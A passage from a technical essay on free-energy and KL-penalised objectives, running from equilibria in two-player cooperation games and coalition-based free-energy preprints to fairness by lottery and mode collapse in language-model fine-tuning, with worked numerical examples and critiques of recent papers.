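$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3 - 2p)}}$$

which gives $p = 0.80$. This is also the equilibrium equation for $\lambda = 1$, so two selfish people under a common planner behave like two people who each value the other's payoff as much as their own.

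| | Cooperation | Expected payoff each | Score each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Equilibrium | 23% | 1.63 | 1.47 |
| Joint minimisation | 80% | 2.76 | 2.57 |

The equilibrium is worse for both players than tossing coins. If Ana starts from the coin toss and improves her own policy, her score rises from 2.25 to 2.51, but Ben's falls to 1.14. When he improves his own policy in turn, they drift towards the equilibrium. The joint solution isn't stable either, because a selfish player would cooperate only 14 per cent of the time against a partner who cooperates 80 per cent of the time.

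Partial altruism doesn't always help. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each player would rather defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, and with $\beta = 5$ this produces lopsided equilibria in addition to the symmetric one. In one of them, Ana cooperates 8 per cent of the time and Ben 99 per cent, so she gets 4.79 on average and he gets 0.26. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that interactions in society at large may similarly settle into a free energy equilibrium in which a handful of agents control the others to their detriment. It leaves for future work which equilibria are desirable and how to reach them.

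### Agents that model each other

*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) simulates active inference agents that play the same game repeatedly. Each agent keeps separate beliefs about every other player and uses them to plan its next move. Its target over joint actions depends only on its own payoffs, as in the selfish column of the table of targets.

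The games included Chicken and the Stag Hunt, each of which has more than one Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but the worst result is when neither does. The lopsided game between the half-altruists has the same structure. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together gives the best result, but only if nobody backs out.

When there are several equilibria, the players' starting point can determine which one they reach. The inequality-averse players with $\beta = 5$ are in a Stag Hunt. If both start by expecting more than about 91 per cent cooperation and keep adjusting to each other, they reach 99 per cent, but if they start just below 91 per cent, cooperation falls almost to zero. The set of starting points that lead to a given equilibrium is its *basin of attraction*. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used the expected free energy of the whole group to characterise these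 basins.

They also found that adaptation by individual agents does not necessarily minimise the group's total expected free energy, which rose in a three-player version of Chicken. This can happen even without hidden states or curiosity, because in games such as the prisoner's dilemma each player's improvement is partly at the other's expense. The simulations therefore count against treating a group of free-energy minimisers as one large free-energy minimiser. They cover small games with two or three artificial players, so they do not show how often individual adaptation fails to minimise expected free energy in real groups.

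### Free energy over coalitions

Two preprints from 2026 make much larger claims. Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, consider every *coalition* $C$, meaning every subset of the agents, and give it an energy $E(C)$, which is the free energy its members reach when they optimise their beliefs together. The collective free energy of a distribution $P$ over coalitions is

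$$\mathcal{F}(P) = \mathbb{E}_P[E(C)] - \frac{1}{\beta} H(P)$$

where smaller values are better. The best distribution is proportional to $e^{-\beta E(C)}$. This part is sound and familiar, since it is the target distribution with a uniform reference and coalitions in place of trajectories. It is also very general. Any distribution that gives every coalition some probability has this form for a suitable energy, so it is no surprise that Bouchaffra and colleagues can present the Ising model of magnetism and Boltzmann machines as special cases.

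The connection to game theory is weaker. According to one theorem, this distribution induces an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, but the theorem puts no bound on $\epsilon$. In Ana and Ben's game with selfish players, neither player can gain more than 2 by deviating, so every pair of policies is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium with $\epsilon = 2$.

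The converse claim is that any cooperative game has an energy function for which its Nash equilibrium coincides with the best distribution. But a cooperative game, in the technical sense, specifies only what each coalition can achieve, so it has no Nash equilibria unless individual choices are added. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) adds that for very large $\beta$ the distribution concentrates on the most valuable coalitions and so recovers the Nash equilibria. For Ana and Ben, the most valuable coalition is the pair, which can earn 6 in total by cooperating, but mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium when they are selfish.

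Bouchaffra and colleagues measure cooperation by the *Harsanyi dividend*, the part of a coalition's value that its smaller subsets don't account for. If Ana and Ben can each secure 1 alone and a total of 6 together, the pair's dividend is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. The paper interprets a positive dividend as cooperation, but it defines the dividend in two ways that give opposite signs. In one definition the dividends add up to the value, so the pair's dividend is 4, and in the other they add up to the energy, which is the value with its sign reversed, so the pair's dividend is −4.

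#### The inverted U

Both preprints predict that an agent's influence on its group first rises and then falls as its senses become more precise. According to Bouchaffra and colleagues, an imprecise agent infers too little to be useful, and a very precise one fits its beliefs to noise that only it receives. They measure influence by the *Shapley value*, an agent's average contribution over all the coalitions it might join.

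They report inverted U-shaped curves for 50 neurons, 30 fish and 5 learning agents, with peaks at precisions of 0.71, 2.70 and 2.59. All three tests are simulations of a Gaussian model in which each agent has one hidden state and noisy observations, and they use no neural recordings or observations of fish. The researchers computed the coalition energies from formulas. Similar curves from one family of models are much weaker evidence for the universal pattern they claim than similar curves from brains, shoals and software would be. For the fish, the main text reports a fit to a parabola with an $R^2$ of 1.00, but the caption of the same graph gives 0.88.

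The measure has a further problem. Shapley values always add up to the value of the whole group, so the average influence in a group of $N$ agents is the group's value divided by $N$. For the neurons, the researchers varied the precision of all the agents together and reported this average. The curve shows the precision at which the group's value peaks, but not whether an agent with sharper senses than its neighbours gains or loses influence over them. Testing this would require changing one agent's precision while holding the others fixed.

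*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* also has a theorem linking the peaks of individual influence to stationary points of a collective free energy. Part of such a link is automatic, because if every agent's Shapley value peaks at the same precision, the group's value, which is their sum, peaks there too.

### Fairness by lottery

In an example Mark Machina used in 1989, a mother has two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to her daughter or her son. If her target gives each child a probability of one half, the coin toss has a divergence of 0 and a sure award has a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. She prefers the lottery to both of its outcomes, which violates the independence axiom in the same way as the paraglider's lottery did, but here the preference seems reasonable.

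Peter Diamond had raised a similar case in 1967 against John Harsanyi, who argued that a rational society should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the treat is worth 1 to either child and the weights are equal, the sum is 1 whether one child is sure to get the treat or a coin toss decides, so society should be indifferent under Harsanyi's rule. Diamond replied that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

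Aversion to unequal outcomes doesn't capture a preference for tossing a coin over giving the treat to one child outright. Either way, one child ends up with the treat and the other without it, so if we apply a utility like Fehr and Schmidt's to each final outcome and then average, we get the same result for both procedures. To favour the toss, we would have to average first and compare the children's expected shares, which are equal under the toss and unequal when one child is sure to get the treat.

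#### Putting the procedure in the outcome

Defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes are described too coarsely. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter gets the treat because her mother chose her". If the mother assigns a utility of 1 to an award by fair toss and 0 to an award by choice, the toss has an expected utility of 1 and her preferences satisfy every axiom. The trajectory notation suits this reply because a trajectory is a whole course of events, including how the treat was awarded.

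The finer description also settles whether the mother should toss again. In Machina's example, the losing child points out that she preferred a toss to a sure award, so she should toss again. If her target covers only who has the treat, and she recalculates the divergence after each toss, the child is right and she will never hand over the treat. The mother answers that the child already had a chance, which is consistent if her preferences take account of the earlier toss.

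Treating the fairness of the draw as part of the outcome creates two problems. Expected-utility theory requires an agent to compare all lotteries over outcomes, including one that is certain to yield "the daughter gets the treat after a fair draw". No such lottery could exist, since a draw that is certain to favour the daughter isn't fair. Also, unless we limit in advance what the description of an outcome may include, no pattern of choice can count against the theory.

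A coin rigged to favour the daughter every time produces the same events as a fair toss that she happens to win, so a utility can score the two differently only if the trajectory records whether the coin was fair. The divergence needs no such record because it compares probabilities. It gives the rigged coin a score of 0.69, the same as giving her the treat outright.

But the divergence can also make the mother seem more concerned with fairness than she is. With a uniform reference, a mother who does not care which child gets the treat or how that is decided has the same target of one half each, so she also ranks the coin toss first. If she thinks her daughter needs the treat slightly more, by 1 unit of utility at $\beta = 1$, her target becomes 73 to 27, and she would prefer a coin loaded to match. Someone who believes that one child has the stronger claim but still wants an even draw has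 to set the target to one half directly or give the even draw a utility of its own. If the reference contains the coin's real probabilities, as in the repaired version of the gamble, tossing it scores no better than a sure award, so the preference for a lottery disappears.

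## Training a language model: preferences over whole texts

A *language model* is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Unlike the mother, who hands out her treat once, it may answer the same request thousands of times, making new random choices each time. Developers first train the model to imitate a very large collection of writing. They then adjust it so that it more often writes texts people like, commonly using a divergence objective.

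Here a text $x$ is a trajectory, its words are the actions, and the state is what the model has written so far. Each new word goes on the end, so the dynamics are deterministic and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. A policy can therefore match its target exactly, as it could in the maze.

### Reward minus a penalty for change

The reward $r(x)$ may come from a checker that gives 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, it comes from a second model, which has learned to predict which of two texts a person would choose. Let $p_0$ be the original model and $\pi$ the model in training. The developer maximises

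$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - w\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0)$$

The *penalty weight* $w$ is $1/\beta$ in the notation used so far. (Most papers on language models write $\beta$ for $w$ itself.) This is the free energy $F$ from the beginning, with the original model as the reference distribution, so the same identity gives

$$J(\pi) = w \log Z - w\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/w}$$

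The one best model is therefore the target $p^*$ itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for language models.

Suppose a model has to describe the sea in two words and can write only four texts.

| Text | Reward | Original model | Strong penalty, w = 2 | Weak penalty, w = 0.2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep blue | 1 | 50% | 36.3% | 0.04% | 0% |
| deep green | 2 | 30% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 0% |
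| cold grey | 2 | 15% | 17.9% | 1.9% | 0% |
| cold iron | 3 | 5% | 9.9% | 94.2% | 100% |

The average reward is 1.55 for the original model, 1.74 with the strong penalty and 2.94 with the weak one. Writing one word at a time, the model with the strong penalty starts with "deep" 72 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent for the original model, and follows it with "blue" about half the time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call what the last column shows *distribution collapse*. Better exploration would not prevent it, because "cold iron" has the highest reward. A more accurate reward would not prevent it either, since people who think one description is the best may still not want to read it every time. Korbak and his colleagues list earlier work, on tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and computer code,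 in which maximising reward made texts less fluent and more repetitive.

### The reward as evidence

Conditioning on success, as with the walkers in the maze, gives the same two middle columns. The original model is the prior, and the reward is the evidence. Halving $w$ has the same effect as receiving the same evidence twice.

Korbak and colleagues derive the whole objective from this by variational inference, which they use because a trained model usually can't represent the Bayesian answer exactly. They think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates the choice of a target distribution of texts from the choice of how to approximate it. A developer who wants to ban swearing, for example, can choose the target $p_0(x)\,b(x)/Z$, where $b(x)$ is 0 for texts that contain a swear word and 1 for all others. (The paper prints these two values the wrong way round.) The developer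 can then train a model towards this target, or leave the original model unchanged and redraw any text that contains a swear word.

Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence leads to collapse, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to think that the divergence matters, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian description is more correct, because both descriptions of the penalised objective have the same optimum. In ordinary statistics the data determine how far to move from the prior, but here the developer decides that by setting $w$. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little guidance on such choices and doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square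 root of the divergence during training.

The equivalence also applies only to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that training approaches the equivalence as it converges, and notes that in practice explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the model had moved a certain distance from the original.

### Half of all biographies

Suppose a developer wants half of the biographies a model writes to be about women. No single biography can meet or violate this requirement, because it concerns the whole collection. Let $q$ be the share about women, and let $R_w$ and $R_m$ be the highest rewards available for a biography of a woman and of a man. Without a KL term, the best expected reward for a given share is

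$$q\,R_w + (1-q)\,R_m$$

This is largest at $q = 1$ if $R_w$ is higher and at $q = 0$ if $R_m$ is higher. If they are equal, every share is equally good. A fixed reward can therefore make an even split as good as every other share but never better, just as no utility function made the paraglider's lottery better than its best outcome.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, build a target that does single out the even split. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Among all distributions in which $\phi$ averages 0.5, they choose the one with the smallest divergence from the original model:

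$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[\phi] = 0.5$$

The solution is again exponential, $p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{\lambda \phi(x)}$. In the original model, 7.4 per cent of biographies were about women, so $e^\lambda$ has to be 0.926/0.074, or 12.5, and $\lambda$ is 2.53. Each biography of a woman becomes 6.8 times as probable as before, and each biography of a man about half as probable. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

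This is the optimum for a fixed reward of 2.53 per biography of a woman with a penalty weight of 1. With a KL term, a fixed reward can therefore produce the even split, but only if it is chosen for the particular original model and penalty weight. With half the penalty weight, the same reward would make 93 per cent of the biographies about women. With a penalty weight of 1 and an original model that wrote about women 20 per cent of the time, the result would be 76 per cent. Khalifa and his colleagues instead choose the proportion first. They sample texts from the original model, weight each by $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$, and adjust $\lambda$ until the weighted average of $\phi(x)$ is close to that proportion.

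The formula gives the relative probability of two finished texts but doesn't show how to write a text word by word, so the researchers trained a model to approximate the target. They minimised the divergence with the target as its first argument, using samples from an existing model, weighted to stand in for samples from the target. The original model was GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. The table gives three of their six experiments.

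| Experiment | Biographies about | Wanted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proportion | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four proportions at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Scientists only, half of them women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

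The paper's main text gives 35.6 per cent instead of 36.7 for the first experiment. The exact target contains 50 per cent women, so the shortfall comes from the approximation. Part of it may come from the first step, because the researchers stopped adjusting $\lambda$ when the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows a single proportion to be wrong by up to 10 percentage points.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary KL-penalised training on requirements that apply to every text. In one test, every text had to be very positive. Among 10,000 texts from the model trained with the KL penalty, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times and another sentence 3,560 times. With a yes-or-no reward, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective keeps the original model's proportions among the texts that qualify, so repetition on this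 scale almost certainly arose in training.

### Does the objective cause the loss of variety?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself is often to blame. (*Mode collapse* means that a model concentrates on one kind of good answer and drops the others.) They compare two texts at the optimum, where $Z$ cancels:

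$$\log \frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \log \frac{p_0(x_1)}{p_0(x_2)} + \frac{r(x_1) - r(x_2)}{w}$$

If two texts are equally probable under the original model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.001 makes the higher-reward text $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times as probable as the other. GX-Chen and his colleagues call this weight commonly used. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every option a positive probability if the original model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But a positive probability can be as small as one in $10^{43}$, and a text that improbable will never be sampled in practice.

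When two texts have the same reward, the second term is zero and their original probability ratio remains, whatever the penalty. In the example, "deep green" is twice as probable as "cold grey" in every column where either appears. Lowering the penalty can make a rare text more probable than a common one only if the rare text has the higher reward. "Cold iron" becomes more probable than "deep green" when $w$ falls below $1/\ln 6$, or about 0.56.

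These results are exact, but they support a narrower claim than the paper's title. With yes-or-no rewards, the optimum keeps the correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the original model, so it doesn't make them less varied. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The paper's formula predicts that the ratio of ones to twos should stay as it was in the original model. Unless that model hardly ever wrote 2, training reduced variety more than the objective required.

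The same applies to a loss that researchers often report for reasoning models. *Pass@k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which training on checkable answers raised pass@1 but could lower pass@k. Suppose a model at first solves every problem on 20 per cent of attempts, and after training always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while its pass@16 falls from 97 to 50. At the exact optimum this couldn't happen. If the original model solves a problem with probability $a$, the optimum solves it with probability

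$$\frac{a\,e^{1/w}}{a\,e^{1/w} + 1 - a}$$

which is higher than $a$ for every problem the original model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A fall in pass@k must therefore come from training that misses the optimum, for instance because improving on one problem changes the answers to another.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that all good texts are equally probable at the optimum. They choose a threshold for what counts as good and take the good text $z$ that is most probable under the original model. Every good text $x$ then gets the reward

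$$\bar r(x) = r(z) + w\,\big[\log p_0(z) - \log p_0(x)\big]$$

In the example, with a threshold of 2 and $w = 0.2$, "deep green" keeps its reward of 2, "cold grey" rises to 2.14 and "cold iron" falls from 3 to 2.36. Each of the three then has a probability of 33.2 per cent. The method removes the distinctions among texts above the threshold, so it makes sense only if the developer doesn't care about those differences.

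In the test with two numbers, many runs with the new rewards came close to an even split. In a test on creative requests to a chatbot, the better of the new method's two versions produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.01 for the original model and 3.96 for GRPO, a common training method. It also scored highest with a reward model that wasn't used in training. But on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning, every trained model was less varied than the original, including both versions of the new method. In a search for drug molecules, the number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose only from 6,569 to 6,834 in one task.

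### Training towards the whole target

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues take another approach to variety. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a model to match a reward-shaped distribution by minimising the square of

$$\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \beta\, \hat r(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

where a small extra network learns $\log Z$ and $\hat r$ is the reward, rescaled by comparison with other answers to the same question. If this expression is zero for every text, the model equals $p_0\,e^{\beta \hat r}/Z$. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with maximising reward, but it is the same kind of target as the one for KL-penalised training. What differs is mainly how the model approaches it and how strong the penalty is. They set $\beta$ to 15, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.067.

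They compared FlowRL with GRPO and PPO, an older method, on six sets of maths problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model size | Original | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL had the best average at both sizes, although GRPO did better on one of the six sets at each size. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the variety of the solutions, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next best. These results are for a complete training method, so they don't isolate the effect of the target. When the researchers removed a correction for using answers from a slightly older version of the model, the smaller model's average fell to 26.7 per cent, well below GRPO's. They also divided the log probabilities by the length of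 the text to keep training stable, so $p^*$ is no longer the exact solution of the loss they minimised.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) objects that FlowRL still puts the model first in the divergence, which tends to make it settle on one peak of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that the order matters when a model is too simple to represent the target, as in Levine's example of a policy with one peak, but that a flexible model can reach the target with either order. Both points can be true. A flexible model may still never reach its optimum, because a model that learns only from its own texts can't get a reward for a kind of text it has stopped writing.

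*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes changing the target itself. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare outcomes count for more and the model ends up choosing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The four descriptions of the sea would then have probabilities of 12.5, 25, 25 and 37.5 per cent. The divisor has to stay fixed during each update. Otherwise the probabilities cancel and the average is the sum of all the rewards, whatever the model does.

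#### Proportions as a moving reward

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the biographies with a reward that depends on how often the model gives each kind of answer. For each question, it samples a group of answers, sorts them into categories and compares each category's share with its target share. One version of the reward is $\log p^*(z) - \log \hat p(z)$, where $p^*(z)$ is the target share of category $z$ and $\hat p(z)$ is its share in the group. Suppose the targets for Hindi and Chinese are both 20 per cent. If one answer in 16 is in Hindi, that answer gets 1.16. If half the answers are in Chinese, each of those gets −0.92. The paraglider's reward for a place likewise changed with her record of visits.

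They started from a four-billion-parameter model that they had trained to write maths solutions in five human languages, or programs in five programming languages, using each language about equally often. Training on correctness alone made the model drift towards one language. The last column covers runs that rewarded both correctness and matching a target, which was equal shares of either all five languages or three of them.

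| Problems | Drift under correctness alone | Accuracy, correctness alone | Accuracy with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | Chinese | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH, competition maths | Spanish | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests, programming | Python | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

With equal shares as the target, matching worked almost perfectly on the maths problems, but accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training on correctness alone. Kulkarni and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop comes from using languages in which the model is weaker and how much from worse answers within a language.

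All of these runs had a KL penalty, so the drift can be judged against the exact optimum. With a weak penalty and a yes-or-no reward, a language's share of the answers to a question should be its starting share times its accuracy, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Two languages that start out equal, with accuracies of 90 and 60 per cent, would end up with 60 and 40 per cent of the answers. A strong concentration in one language therefore looks like a product of the training process rather than of the objective, like the repeated sentence about journalism.

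Matching can also fail in a way that its reward can't correct. In some runs, a category that should have been common fell below 2 per cent of answers. When all the answers in a group belong to the same category, they get the same reward for matching. The method learns from differences in reward within the group, so it then has no signal to bring the missing category back.

### Whether current training keeps the penalty

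Recent papers on training language models differ on the KL term in practice as well as in theory. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* states that most practical methods include one. Kulkarni and colleagues use a weight of 0.04. By contrast, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* sets the weight to zero throughout, to study the effect of the reward alone, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) writes the conventional objective as expected reward with no penalty. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) lists the penalty as one of several ways to limit the loss of variety, along with mixing rewards, stopping early and adding randomness when the model writes. These papers don't document how companies train their commercial reasoning models, so we can't tell from them whether those models keep the term.

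For yes-or-no rewards, even a very small penalty changes which models are optimal. With any positive penalty weight, there is one optimum, and it keeps the original model's proportions among the correct answers. With a weight of zero, every mixture of correct answers is optimal, including one that always gives the same solution, and which mixture the model ends up with depends on the details of training.
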